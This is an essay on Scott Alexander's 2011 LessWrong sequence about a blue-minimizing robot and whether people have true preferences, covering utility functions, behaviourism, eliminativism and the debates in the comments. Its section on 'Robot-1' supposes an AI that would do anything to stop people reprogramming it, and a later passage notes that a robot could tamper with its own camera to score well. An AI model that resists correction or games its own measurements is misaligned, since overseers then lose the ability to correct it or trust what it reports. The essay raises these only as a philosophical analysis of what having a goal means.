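# Scott Alexander's "Blue-Minimizing Robot" posts and whether people have preferences

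## The posts, their setting and the terms they use

"The Blue-Minimizing Robot" is a sequence of sixteen essays on human motivation that Scott Alexander published on the forum LessWrong in July 2011, under the pen name Yvain. The sequence is named after its opening essay, about a robot that fires a laser at anything its camera registers as blue. Alexander argues that much of what people do comes from responses to particular situations, with no underlying preference that produces them all. He says people notice a pattern in their past behaviour and call it a preference. He makes this argument near the end of the sequence, in "Secrets of the eliminati", whose title puns on eliminativism, a position in the philosophy of mind.

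If Alexander is right, it is hard to learn what people value by watching what they do, because their behaviour may have no single source. This mattered in practice to LessWrong readers because they were interested in artificial intelligence.

### LessWrong in 2011

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, founded LessWrong in 2009 for people who wanted to catch their own biases, weigh evidence well and choose actions that served their goals. Members wrote essays, voted them up or down and argued in the comments. Alexander, then a medical student and later a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, joined early. The LessWrong Wiki's *2009 Articles* includes several pieces he wrote as Yvain. By the following summer he was one of the site's most popular writers. When a commenter in the July *Open Thread* (2010) listed the most upvoted of the previous quarter's 120 or so posts, the first two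 were his. *The Library of Scott Alexandria*, a 2015 guide to Alexander's best essays, links to the first and last essays of the robot sequence.

Yudkowsky had also co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a research group that worked towards what LessWrong members called Friendly AI (FAI), a very capable AI that reliably acts for human good. Members discussed the subject throughout the forum. GreaterWrong, a second website that displays LessWrong's posts, lists threads from the week the sequence began titled "Topics to discuss CEV" and "Do I have what it takes to work on FAI?" CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that a Friendly AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

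One reader of the sequence complained that Alexander's view didn't help decide which utility function to give a Friendly AI. The reply described a common proposal for building one, which is to find out what humans prefer and then do that. This assumes that humans have preferences.

### Utility functions and revealed preferences

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. If someone's holiday has three possible outcomes, their utility function might assign 10 to a week by the sea, 6 to a week in the mountains and 0 to a week at home. A utility-maximizer is an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility, which it calculates by multiplying the utility of each outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, then adding up the results.

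This person might be offered a choice between a guaranteed week in the mountains and a lottery with a 50% chance of the sea and a 50% chance of staying at home. The mountains score 6 and the lottery scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so they choose the mountains. If the chance of the sea rises to 70%, the lottery scores 7 and they choose it instead. The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. If the mountains scored 4, the three options would rank the same, but the person would choose even the 50% lottery. The scale is arbitrary, because multiplying all three numbers by ten and then adding ten to each would change none of the person's choices.

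Nobody can measure such numbers directly, so economists usually infer them from choices. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what someone does rather than says. If the traveller claims to love the mountains but books a trip to the sea every year when both trips cost the same, the bookings reveal a preference for the sea.

An economist who says the traveller has a utility function may mean only that the traveller's choices fit one. A stronger claim is that something in the traveller's head holds the function's values and causes the bookings. Alexander mainly disputes the stronger claim, though he has doubts about the weaker one too. In *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, the closing essay, he grants that one could probably write an equation for a person's tendencies, meaning dispositions to act a certain way in a certain situation, but he is reluctant to call that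 equation a preference.

### Behaviourism and the plan of the sequence

Alexander's alternative to the utility-maximizer is the "behavior-executor", a system that carries out fixed responses to situations without aiming at any outcome. He introduces the term in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* and says there that he will begin with behaviourism, which he describes as one of the earliest theories to treat people as behavior-executors.

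Behaviourists study what an animal or person does, and in what circumstances, and leave inner states such as wishes out of the explanation. John Watson founded the school and, according to Baylor University's *Learning*, drew much from Ivan Pavlov's experiments with dogs. Behaviourists distinguish two kinds of learning, as a psychology lecturer explains in an MIT OpenCourseWare course. In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one stimulus goes with another, and in operant conditioning it learns what follows from its own actions. Reinforcement, as Alexander uses the word, belongs mostly to the second kind: reward makes a behaviour more frequent and punishment makes it less so. A pigeon that gets food when it pecks a lever pecks it more often, and this can be described without mentioning anything the pigeon wants.

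The essays came out almost daily. Most of the dates in the table come from the daily listings at GreaterWrong.

| July 2011 | Posts | What they add |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The Blue-Minimizing Robot | The thought experiment and the term "behavior-executor" |
| 5–7 | Basics of Animal Reinforcement; Basics of Human Reinforcement; Time and Effort Discounting | How reward and punishment shape behaviour, and how delay and effort weaken the pull of a reward |
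| 9–10 | Wanting vs. Liking Revisited; Prospect Theory | The gap between being driven towards a thing and enjoying it; how people weigh gains against losses |
| 10–11 | Physical and Mental Behavior; Voluntary Behavior, Conscious Thoughts | Reinforcement of thoughts as well as of actions |
| 12–15 | Trivers on Self-Deception; To what degree do we have goals? | The biologist Robert Trivers's theory that people deceive themselves for social advantage; whether the unconscious has goals of its own |
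| 16–17 | The limits of introspection; Ego syntonic thoughts and values; Approving reinforces low-effort behaviors | How poorly people know the causes of their own acts, and which urges they accept as theirs |
| 18 or later | Connectionism | A model of the brain as a network in which reinforcement has a natural place |
| 20 | Secrets of the eliminati | The argument that people have no true preferences |
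| 20 or later | Tendencies in reflective equilibrium | What might still deserve the name of preference |

The order of the last few posts is uncertain. The LessWrong Wiki's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot (sequence)* and the forum's current index, *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, both put the connectionism essay before "Secrets of the eliminati". But Alexander ends "Secrets" by promising to explain connectionism in the next post. Perhaps he wrote "Secrets" first and held it back for a day or two. The argument runs more smoothly if connectionism comes after "Secrets". Both indexes also leave out "Behaviorism: Beware Anthropomorphizing Humans", which Alexander posted less than two hours before the robot essay and which belongs with it by subject.

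Up to 11 July, Alexander mostly explains how behaviour comes about. From the essay on Trivers, which GreaterWrong dates to 12 July, he turns to the stories people tell about their behaviour. The two essays that GreaterWrong dates to 17 July discuss psychiatry's distinction between ego-syntonic urges, which a person endorses as their own, and ego-dystonic urges, which they experience as alien or unwanted. Someone who keeps meaning to study a language but never opens the book has an ego-syntonic goal that produces very little behaviour.

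### How far reinforcement reaches

Alexander is not a strict behaviourist, and he acknowledges the limits of behaviourism in his early essays. In *Basics of Human Reinforcement* (2011), he discusses the problem that people avoid many things they have never tried. For example, hardly anyone would make a rude gesture at the actor Mr. T, even though hardly anyone has done so and suffered for it.

Part of his answer is that the effect of a punishment spreads to similar cases. Watson showed an eight-month-old boy, Little Albert, a white rat while making a frightening noise, until the child feared the rat. Albert then also feared rabbits and Santa Claus's beard. People also learn by watching what happens to others, and they respond to rewards that have no biological value in themselves, such as money, which is only coloured paper that everyone has learned can buy things. Alexander adds status,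 and the satisfaction people take in living up to their own values, which he admits would make a good behaviourist cringe.

Alexander finds that this still leaves some cases unexplained. For example, a patient may quit smoking because a doctor warns of cancer, despite never having had trouble from cigarettes or seen anyone else have it. Alexander suggests that the advice creates a weak link in the brain between smoking and cancer, which carries a little motivating force. The weakness of the link would explain why most patients ignore the doctor and why some of them stop after a first heart attack. He calls this a wild guess. A commenter, Vladimir_M, pointed out that smokers obey smoking bans under threat of a modest fine, before they have ever paid one. This is awkward for Alexander's guess because it implies that words alone can sometimes create a strong link, and his account doesn't predict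 which words will.

The guess about links draws on connectionism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, connectionists hope to explain human intellectual abilities with artificial neural networks, which are simplified models of the brain made of many units and weighted connections. In Alexander's illustration, a unit with an activity of 0.5 has two outgoing links, one of strength 0.33 and one of strength −0.5. It passes on the product of activity and strength, so one neighbour receives 0.165 and the other receives −0.25, which damps that neighbour's activity. The network learns by changing the strengths. If it failed to recognise a wooden chair, a training program might raise the link from "is made of wood" to "chair" to 0.3. Raising it straight to the maximum would wipe out what the network had learned from earlier cases. Reward can shape motivation in the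 same way, by strengthening whichever links led to the rewarded act.

On this picture, behaviourism is the simple case of a more general theory. Alexander also liked networks of this kind because even a crude web of associations can answer a question about Mongol warlords with "Genghis Khan" without storing a sentence stating that he was one. Two decades earlier, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) had argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if a certain family of connectionist models turned out to be right, the everyday idea of belief would be in serious doubt. Their conclusion depends heavily on that condition, and so does Alexander's use of connectionism. He told commenters that he knew little about the networks beyond a few review articles.

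### Reductionism and eliminativism

Philosophers who reject the soul still disagree about whether beliefs and desires exist. Reductionists hold that these mental states are real and consist of smaller physical or computational parts. Eliminativists hold that some or all of the mental states of everyday psychology do not exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, modern eliminativists expect such states to have "no home, at any level of analysis" in an accurate account of the mind.

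The best-known eliminativists are Paul and Patricia Churchland. Paul Churchland set out the main arguments in a 1981 article, and Patricia Churchland drew on brain science in her 1986 book *Neurophilosophy*. They argue against folk psychology, the rough theory people ordinarily use to explain one another's behavior. A typical law of that theory is that people who want something tend to do what they believe is the best way to get it.

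The philosopher Steven Savitt clarified the dispute in 1974 by distinguishing two ways in which a better theory can replace an older one. Physicists learned that light was a form of electromagnetic radiation, but they didn't conclude that light didn't exist. Modern accounts of schizophrenia and Tourette's syndrome, however, included nothing that corresponded to the demons of earlier explanations, and people stopped believing in demons. Reductionists expect a better theory to explain what desire is, as happened with light, while eliminativists expect it to show that there is no such thing, as happened with demons.

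Alexander's version is looser. He writes in "Secrets" that someone who denies the soul can either reduce mental states to smaller components or stop talking about them entirely. But people can have reasons to drop a word even when the thing it names exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of weeds. Weeds exist, but botanists have no use for the category because it groups unrelated plants according to human convenience. Some writers now also use "eliminativism" for the view that certain mental categories are like weeds in this way.

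Alexander also describes eliminativists as wanting to prove that humans have no goals "until you start looking at high level abstractions". This description allows for goals at the higher level, whereas eliminativists like the Churchlands would deny them there too. His own position on preferences looks closer to the botanist's view of weeds than to the modern doctor's view of demons. Anyone can see the pattern in a person's behaviour, but he objects to people citing it as the cause of that behaviour.

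Alexander also has a different target from the philosophers, who argue mostly about belief. He argues about goals and preferences, and belief comes up only in passing, in the connectionism essay and in an example about a sceptic in a haunted house. A commenter on the closing essay asked why he kept writing "tendency" where philosophers would write "intuition". Alexander answered that "intuition" implies a belief and "tendency" implies an action, and that he was avoiding words that imply beliefs because he was unsure whether beliefs exist.

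## What the robot shows about having a goal

Alexander opens with a machine because nobody has to guess what goes on inside it. The robot in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* carries a camera and a laser on a turret, and its entire program is a short loop:

1. Move forward a set distance.
2. Sweep the camera across the scene, continuously calculating the average colour of the image as three numbers, one each for red, green and blue.
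3. If the blue number passes a threshold, stop and fire the laser at the blue area.
4. Start again.

Anyone watching the robot would say its purpose is to rid the world of blue things. Alexander looks for situations in which this description and the program predict different behaviour. The table gives an ordinary case and three awkward ones. He added the last one in the comments.

| Situation | What a robot that wanted to minimize blue would do | What this robot does |
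|---|---|---|
| A blue object | Shoot the object | Shoots the object |
| A grey projector casting a blue hologram | Shoot the projector | Ignores the projector and fires through the hologram, on every visit |
| Someone fitting a lens that inverts colours | Stop the person or, failing that, learn to shoot whatever looks yellow | Lets the lens go on, then shoots yellow objects, which now look blue |
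| Someone coming to reprogram it | Stop the person | Nothing, unless the person is wearing blue |

The four-line program accounts for the robot's behavior in every case, while the description of the robot as minimizing blue is right only about ordinary blue objects. The two differ even without any tricks. A camera records white as full-strength red, green and blue together, so the program, taken literally, would also fire the laser at a bright white wall.

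Alexander next gives the robot human-level intelligence, but puts it in a side module that can't read the program and learns about the robot only by watching it act. The module comes to believe it is on a holy quest against blue. Even if the module learns exactly how a hologram projector works, the robot will still fire through the hologram, because nothing the module knows affects the laser. Once the lens is on, the module is ashamed of shooting yellow things and asks for advice.

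LessWrong readers would have recognised the advisers. A commenter called Quirinus Quirrell explains that robots only pretend to care about blue and really want status. The economist Robin Hanson finds two agents inside the robot, one opposed to blue and one to yellow, and suggests that they take turns. Anna Salamon, who wrote for the forum about pursuing goals effectively, recommends techniques for staying focused. Alexander thinks each of them has part of the answer, but all three assume that the robot has a goal. In his view the mistake came earlier, when people first called it a blue-minimizing robot. He then argues that people make the module's mistake about themselves.

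### Why a more careful description doesn't help

Alexander considers whether the robot has a more elaborate goal than "minimize blue", such as minimizing whatever its current visual system represents as blue, except holograms. This utility function accounts for the lens and the projector, but he objects that it overfits the behaviour, like a curve with enough bends to pass through every known point that then misses the next one. It already needs another exception for the person who comes to reprogram the robot. In the comments, Alexander adds that a robot whose goal was to minimize its perception of blue would fire exactly once, at its own camera, and then stay still until someone turned it off.

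Commenters ran into the same trouble with a simpler proposal. One suggested that the robot at least prefers seeing blue and shooting to seeing blue and not shooting. Another objected that a robot facing a blue-tinted mirror would shoot itself and lose the ability to shoot anything. A third defended the proposal, since a destroyed robot doesn't see blue either. But if the camera were indestructible and the laser weren't, the robot would still fire at the mirror, and would then go on seeing blue without being able to shoot, which is the outcome it is supposed to disfavour. The defender gave up at the point where changing "shooting" to "trying to shoot" didn't help either, because the robot would fire even if the shot were going to damage the part of its program that makes it try.

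A utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the program makes the robot do and 0 to everything else will always fit the robot's behavior. So the robot has a utility function in the weak sense in which an economist might say that someone's choices fit one. But this function is useless, because a function of the same kind fits a falling rock just as well, and nobody can work it out without already knowing what the robot or the rock will do.

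The people who built the robot did have a goal. Alexander supposes that they worked for the US Department of Homeland Security and wanted to fight terrorists who wore blue uniforms and had no access to holograms or inverting lenses. The program works well against those terrorists. He calls crediting the robot with the department's goal "a confusion of levels", and thinks the goal was lost as soon as someone turned it into code. He also suggests that the robot might be surgical, destroying cancer cells that doctors have marked with blue dye. The same program would suit both jobs, so nobody could tell its purpose from the code alone.

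One commenter thought the word "goal" could still apply to both the designer and the robot, but with only partly the same meaning, since both work towards the same end and only the designer intends it. Stuart Armstrong's *The blue minimising robot and model splintering* (2021) also starts from the gap between what the designer intends and what the robot does, which the hologram and the lens expose.

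### Robot-1 and the thermostat

When readers pressed him, Alexander explained what he would count as a goal. He imagined "Robot-1", which has the goal of killing terrorists. If a hacker tried to reprogram it to make automobiles, Robot-1 would do anything it could to stop him, because a change of goal would leave more terrorists alive. For Alexander, a goal stays the same across contexts, and a system that has one will defend it. The blue robot fails this test even if its goal is to follow its program, since it would do nothing to stop someone from replacing the program.

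Robot-1 also runs on a program, but Alexander argues that some programs amount to having a goal, while others look like goals only in familiar conditions. He compares the two descriptions of the blue robot to Einstein's and Newton's mechanics, which agree in most cases but differ in extreme ones.

However, the test conflates having a goal with defending it. A chess program keeps finding new ways to win across a great many positions, but it does nothing to stop anyone from switching it off. To protect its goal, a system also needs to know that it is a physical thing, that people can alter it, and that an altered version would act differently. Conversely, an engineer could add a line to the blue robot's program that fires the laser whenever someone opens its control panel. The robot would then resist reprogramming by reflex, but it would be no closer to wanting anything. Finding new means to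 the same end therefore seems to be better evidence of a goal than self-defence.

Richard Kennaway, whose earlier posts on control theory had helped Alexander form his view, thought the blue robot had a goal. He compared Alexander's reasoning to saying that the robot is made of atoms and so has no goal. A control system acts to keep some variable close to a set value, called the reference. Kennaway identified the variable as the number of blue objects and the reference as zero. The difference between them is the error, and firing the laser reduces it. The robot's goal is to keep the error at zero. It needn't know that it has this goal or look for better ways to achieve it.

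Alexander replied that the program contains no variable for the number of blue objects. He could find only a stimulus, seeing blue, and a response, firing the laser. Kennaway answered that the robot's surroundings make it a control system, because in the world it was built for, shooting blue objects destroys them. He offered a thermostat as a clearer example. On a workbench it is just a stimulus-response device that flips a switch when its sensor passes a certain temperature, but when connected to a room's heating it holds the temperature steady.

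If someone sets a thermostat to 20°C and puts a candle beside it that warms the sensor by 3 degrees, the thermostat cuts the heating until the sensor reads 20°C again, and by then the rest of the room is at 17°C. An observer who didn't know about the thermostat would conclude that candles cool rooms. Kennaway thought behaviourists made this kind of mistake about animals by treating a disturbance as the cause of a response when the animal was acting to keep some perception steady.

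The candle gives the thermostat a false reading, much as the lens gives the robot one, but few people would say that the thermostat had stopped controlling temperature. Kennaway likewise said that a robot surrounded by laser-proof blue objects would still be a control system, though it would face disturbances it couldn't overcome. Arguing over whether it still counted as one would be like arguing over whether a table with a broken leg is still a table.

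Alexander then partly conceded. He noted that on Kennaway's definition, even an animal trained by reward to pull a lever has the goal of pulling it. If Kennaway meant this, Alexander wrote, "I agree that this robot has goals", and he would restate his thesis as the claim that those goals are not context-independent or reflective.

This is a real concession, because the original essay says that the robot isn't maximizing or minimizing anything. But it changes little in Alexander's argument. He and Kennaway expect the same behaviour in all four situations, and the restated thesis still rules out a goal that carries over to situations nobody has observed yet, which anyone trying to infer human values would need.

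Kennaway also believed that people are hierarchies of control systems, with fewer than a dozen levels, in which higher levels set the references for lower ones. His definition of a goal doesn't depend on this much bigger claim, which has little support in the thread. Alexander said that the examples he had found all concerned simple motor tasks, and another commenter had seen no experimental evidence for the theory as an account of thinking. Alexander also asked how the theory would explain why an animal that has never wanted heroin can try it and then choose it over food and water. Kennaway promised to return to the discussion when he had more time.

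### Goals as a way of predicting

For Kennaway, whether something has a goal depends partly on its surroundings. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires if someone can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent. This means working out what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires, and expecting it to do that. Dennett called this method the intentional stance, and distinguished it from predicting a system from its physics or its design.

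The blue robot does poorly by this standard. Assuming that it wants to get rid of blue things works among ordinary objects but fails in the other three situations. Anyone who knows the four-line program can predict its behavior better with less effort.

Later in the sequence, Alexander discusses a harder case, the computer opponent in the strategy game Civilization IV. He supposes that its code has thousands or millions of lines, too many to work through by hand, but he can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win. He knows not to leave a border city undefended, and he expects to face many pikemen if his army has too many mounted units. Dennett would say that the program wants to win, but Alexander calls it a behavior-executor and considers the goal a useful simplification.

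Alexander and Dennett disagree about what it shows when we can predict something's behavior by treating it as having a goal. Alexander can point out that this simplification will fail in some cases, as it did with the hologram. Dennett can reply that every description of a complicated thing fails in some cases, and that wanting something just means showing a pattern this reliable. His reply has some force for the game but much less for the robot, whose behavior stops fitting the pattern as soon as someone brings in a projector. It also makes having a goal a matter of degree, which suits these examples better than a yes or no.

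### A robot that predicts outcomes

In his comment on the essay, Yudkowsky focused instead on how the robot works internally. He said that the robot was "not a consequentialist", meaning that it doesn't choose actions by predicting their results. (This is different from consequentialism in ethics, the theory that the rightness of an act depends on its results.) The robot has no model of the world with which to predict the results of its possible actions, so, he said, it doesn't steer the future towards any particular state when the context changes.

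This explains the hologram case. A system that predicted the results of its actions would predict that the beam would pass through the image and that destroying the projector would remove the blue. This also explains why adding the intelligent module makes no difference, since the module can make both predictions but doesn't control where the laser points. To have a goal, a system must not only model the world but also act on the model's predictions.

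Another commenter tried to turn this idea into a method for finding a system's goals. A fact about the future is a candidate goal if the way it depends on the system's action helps to explain why the system took that action. The more this dependence explains, the better the candidate. The blue robot fires whether or not firing will remove any blue, so the shot's effect on the amount of blue doesn't help to explain why it fires. The commenter planned two posts on the method but later judged a draft of the first to be "just no good".

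Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, doubted that a system's ability to predict outcomes would settle what it wants. He replaced Alexander's robot with one that behaves the same way but predicts outcomes. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour. Its utility function counts blue cells as bad. If each blue cell subtracts one point, a grid with three of them scores −3. The robot predicts that shooting will raise the score to −2 and that holding fire will leave it at −3, so it shoots. By the definitions in these debates, it is a consequentialist system and a utility-maximizer.

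But the real world isn't a flat grid of cells, and Wei Dai asked what the robot "actually wants" there. Its utility function scores grids, so somebody would have to decide which real situations correspond to which grids. A blue cell might stand for a blue surface, for blue light reaching the camera, or for a blue patch in the camera's image. Destroying a hologram projector would remove blue light without removing any blue surface. Putting a cap on the lens would remove the blue from the image and change nothing else. One commenter noted that unless the utility function requires the grid to match reality, tampering with the camera is as good a solution as using the laser. The robot's behaviour can't show which interpretation is right, because the robot never had to distinguish between them.

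De Blanc, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Singularity Institute, had described the general problem a few weeks earlier in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent may define its goal in terms of its ontology, the set of things that its model of the world contains. If it replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent has to resolve this before it can plan. Wei Dai returned to the subject in a post from December 2012, according to *Ontological Crisis*, a topic page on GreaterWrong. He imagined a household robot that collects loose change until a prankster upgrades its model of the world to particle physics. The robot's utility function was written to take coins and furniture as input, so it crashes when it is given particles.

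One commenter suggested that the grid robot wants to take whichever action leaves the fewest blue cells according to its current model. This describes how the robot chooses, but the commenter admitted that it probably matches no coherent utility function over the real world. Wei Dai's example therefore does not refute Yudkowsky's diagnosis of the original robot. It shows that a system can pass his test, by choosing actions for their predicted results, and still have no definite goal outside its own model.

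A commenter called steven0461 asked why anyone should care what such a robot actually wants, since the robot itself doesn't. He argued that people do care what they want because they have something the robot lacks, so an observer can ask them as well as watch what they do on autopilot. If someone asked him what he wanted after his picture of the world had changed completely, he would say that he had some guesses but would like to defer to a smarter version of himself. He also rejected the idea that people are irrational when their stated preferences differ from their revealed ones. Someone may seem to pursue an aim most of the time and still decide, on reflection, that they don't want it.

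Another participant inferred that our actual values come from our being philosophers, not consequentialists. A drawback is that philosophical intuitions, as was noted in the same discussion, vary much more from person to person than basic desires do. Two people who both want food and company may disagree widely about what matters most.

In the sharpest reply, a commenter proposed another robot that behaves like Wei Dai's but gives an excellent answer when asked who should decide what it wants. It says it would like a wiser version of itself to decide, one that knew more and was kinder to strangers, and admits that even this description is probably inadequate. Then it "goes right back to zapping blue". The commenter accepted that asking might work for people, but denied that it was a general way to find out what a system prefers.

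A programmer could give a robot that speech as a recording, so the words alone are poor evidence of a preference. Follow-up questions would help. In a second version of the example, the robot blows up when someone asks it to clarify, while people can usually keep answering. But people can also explain at length why they intend to quit smoking and then smoke anyway later that day.

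## The argument that people have tendencies and no true preferences

The intelligent module watched the robot shoot at blue things and concluded that it wanted them gone. Alexander thinks people arrive at their own preferences in much the same way. He doesn't set his argument out in steps, but in *Secrets of the eliminati* (2011) it amounts to this:

1. Cues in a situation, together with the rewards and punishments that followed in similar situations, explain what a person does there.
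2. People don't consult any single inner quantity, such as a level of aversion to death, in every situation where it would matter.
3. A preference that only summarises someone's behaviour can't explain that behaviour.
4. So people have no true preferences.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a true preference would have to be an inner quantity of this kind. It is hard to deny that a mere summary explains nothing, but Alexander still has to show that a preference is only a summary. He offers three examples.

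### Dinner at six

A reader called ksvanhorn asked how people could get a more accurate picture of their true preferences. Alexander replied that he didn't think there were any. If he eats dinner at six every day, he can sum this up by saying that he prefers to eat at six, but the preference he describes isn't what causes him to eat then.

He gave this answer twice. In the original comment, under his essay *The limits of introspection* (2011), he wrote that it would be "false" to say that a stable preference caused each dinner. In "Secrets" he called this claim "non-explanatory" instead, which is easier to defend. "He ate at six because he prefers to eat at six" adds nothing to a list of his dinners, but a real preference could still have caused them.

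A holiday in a town where the restaurants open at eight would help to settle whether he prefers to eat at six. If only his office hours and the smell of the neighbours' cooking had been bringing him to the table, he would eat at eight without minding. If he preferred six, he would look for a café that served early, or buy bread and cheese. One commenter asked why he couldn't say that he preferred dinner at six if it made him sleep better than dinner at eight. This preference is more than a summary of his behaviour, because it implies that he would eat later on evenings when he didn't care how he slept.

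### Fleeing a fire and refusing cryonics

Cryonics means freezing the dead in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Alexander says its supporters often argued that people strongly dislike death, since anyone in a burning building would try hard to get out. They concluded that people who call death natural and won't sign up are violating their own revealed preferences, probably to look conventional.

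Alexander points out that refusing cryonics is a revealed preference too. One could just as well argue that people who refuse it can't fear death much, and so needn't run from a fire. Both arguments assume a utility function with a single term for death. He thinks it more likely that people have a set of separate behaviours, so that being in a burning building triggers fleeing but thinking about old age doesn't trigger buying cryonics.

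The commenter RobertLumley objected that a single value for longer life could explain both. On this view, a person subtracts the cost of each action from its expected value. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and each chance is the increase in probability that the action produces.

| Action | Added chance of longer life | Value of longer life | Cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
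| Running from the fire | 0.9 | 100 | 1 | 0.9 × 100 − 1 = 89 |
| Signing up for cryonics | 0.02 | 100 | 5 | 0.02 × 100 − 5 = −3 |

This person runs from the fire and refuses cryonics, with the same aversion to death in both cases. They would sign up if they believed the chance was above 5%, or if the cost fell below 2. So the two behaviours are consistent with people having a unified preference about death, but the formula doesn't show that they do.

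A researcher could test the two accounts by asking people how much they think various precautions would improve their chances of survival, and then finding the most they would pay for each. Someone who values a longer life at 100 should pay up to 2 for any precaution they think adds two percentage points, whether it is a smoke alarm or a medical scan. If they would pay 2 for the alarm but only 0.2 for the scan, the first choice implies that they value a longer life at 100 and the second implies 10, so no single value fits both. The researcher could also change only the cue, for instance by offering the alarm in a room that smells of smoke. If the smell raised the price people would pay without changing the odds they stated, that would favour Alexander's account.

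Cryonics would be a poor choice for this test. Someone could reasonably value waking up among strangers in a distant century much less than twenty more years of ordinary life.

Other readers suggested that people flee fires because burning hurts. Caravelle replied that most people would also try to avoid a painless murder, and thought the usual attitude to death was "not today". Leaving a burning building prevents a death today, while cryonics deals with one that seems far off. Caravelle wasn't sure whether this described a behaviour or a general utility function. Alexander's account fits better with a report from a commenter called juped, who did want to flee when thinking about death from old age, but said the urge didn't help with affording the life insurance to pay for cryonics.

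### The sceptic on the staircase

Alexander's third example is a man who knows there are no ghosts but is still uncomfortable in a haunted house. If his head contained a variable for belief in ghosts, it would have to be zero when he talked to fellow sceptics and one when he ran from a creaky staircase at midnight. Reinforcement can explain both behaviours, because thinking that ghosts don't exist makes him feel intelligent and modern, while staying near the staircase makes him afraid.

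This doesn't explain why the staircase frightens someone no ghost has ever hurt, although Alexander could repeat his earlier point that fears spread to similar things and that people pick them up from others. One commenter would have run on the grounds that ghosts don't exist and something else must have made the noise. RobertLumley had no formula for this case and attributed it to irrationality and bias. A defender of utility functions might say that the man thinks a ghost attack is very unlikely but would be extremely bad, though he presumably thought the same when he walked in.

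The example concerns belief, and some readers worried about what would follow if beliefs were rejected along with preferences. A commenter called BobTheBob argued that nobody can be a rational agent without something like beliefs and desires, and asked whether all the forum's claims about rationality were then false or meaningless, or whether they could be restated in terms of tendencies. TheOtherDave answered that economists agree that dollars aren't a fundamental part of reality and still talk about dollars. BobTheBob accepted this as a defence of reductionism, but had understood Alexander to be arguing for elimination.

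Another reader had been trying to find out the truth about the robot and thought that doing so involved having beliefs and goals. If people had neither, the reader would "turn elsewhere". A commenter made a similar objection as a joke. Alexander had written that eliminativists "want to prove" that humans have no goals, and the commenter suggested he must mean that they take actions that tend to result in proving it.

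Paul Churchland had answered this kind of objection with a parody in his 1981 article. In it, a believer in vital spirit, the supposed substance that makes things alive, argues that anyone who denies it must lack it, and so must be dead and unable to mean anything. The argument fails because it assumes that life requires vital spirit. The objection to eliminativism likewise assumes that only someone with beliefs can make a meaningful statement. Churchland's reply shows that eliminativism needn't contradict itself, but it doesn't supply a replacement for belief, and Alexander doesn't have one either.

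The charge of self-contradiction is less of a problem for Alexander than for Churchland, who denies that beliefs exist, because a person can consistently believe that they have no stable preferences. A more serious problem is that the argument undermines advice about how to be rational. LessWrong members used "rational" partly to mean choosing actions that serve one's goals, and someone without goals can't do this well or badly.

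### Predicting other people, and then oneself

Anyone who denies that people have goals has to explain why treating them as though they do works so well. Alexander addressed this a few days before "Secrets". People say that water wants to reach the lowest level and that the heart speeds up because it wants to supply more blood. Even doctors do this, because few can remember every reflex that controls the heart, and assuming that it will pump blood effectively rarely misleads them seriously.

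The same shortcut works for people. Anyone could predict that the next day Barack Obama, then the US president, would eat, sleep, and do things that helped him get re-elected, and that he wouldn't drop a nuclear bomb on Toronto. They could predict this without calculating the state of every synapse in his brain, which nobody could do.

Critics of "Secrets" thought that this kind of success made preferences real. One wrote that no single bit in a JPEG image file makes a particular pixel red, because the information is spread across bits that also do other things, but the pixel is still red. A brain could store a preference in the same way, and nobody would find it by looking for one neuron. A commenter called kybernetikos found that assuming other people had preferences mostly worked for predicting them, and would give up the assumption only for a model that reliably did better.

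Alexander had no such model, and had already said that people were right to despair of predicting humans by treating them as behaviour-executors. The hologram example is a good reason to distrust predictions about unfamiliar situations, but not to deny that preferences exist, because a preference spread across the brain could cause behaviour and still be hard to describe exactly. His third premise applies only to preferences that merely summarise behaviour.

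He went on to suggest that people use the same shortcut on themselves, and are then puzzled when they fail to pursue the goals they have inferred. In *Introspection, What?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a view of this kind, in which someone who often drives across town for Thai food may infer that they like it. But that inference could easily be correct, and the person's liking for Thai food is no less real because they learned of it from their own behaviour.

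### How badly people explain their own choices

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Descartes, who doubted almost everything, insisted that people can mostly be confident about the contents of their own minds. Alexander thought there was good evidence against this, and had argued about some of it with a reader in the comments on the first essay. The reader said that if the robot's program replaced their motor cortex, the part of the brain that drives movement, they would conclude that they had lost control of their body and wouldn't start caring about blue.

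Alexander replied that people in comparable situations often invent reasons. He wrote that when a surgeon stimulates the motor cortex and the patient's arm moves, the patient may explain that they had an itch. Some people paralysed by brain damage say that they could move the arm but don't feel like it. The surgical example is doubtful. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the motor cortex of many conscious patients and reported that they told him he had moved the hand and they hadn't. Denial of paralysis is well documented, but it comes from damage that may also impair the ability to notice the paralysis. Another objection in the thread was that a healthy person would see through the illusion within about a day.

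Most of Alexander's evidence comes from a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. He summarises experiments from the review, among others, in *The limits of introspection*.

| What people did | What influenced them | How they explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Took electric shocks for as long as they could bear | A dummy pill that supposedly caused palpitations and tremors. Those who took it tolerated four times as strong a shock | Only 3 of 12 mentioned the pill. One said that playing with radios as a child had made him used to electricity |
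| Tried to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once | The experimenter brushed against a cord and set it swinging. Most then thought of using a pendulum within 45 seconds | Fewer than a third mentioned the experimenter, even after persistent questioning |
| Chose among articles of clothing in a shop | Position. They chose the rightmost four times as often as the leftmost | They praised the fabric, and virtually all denied that position mattered |
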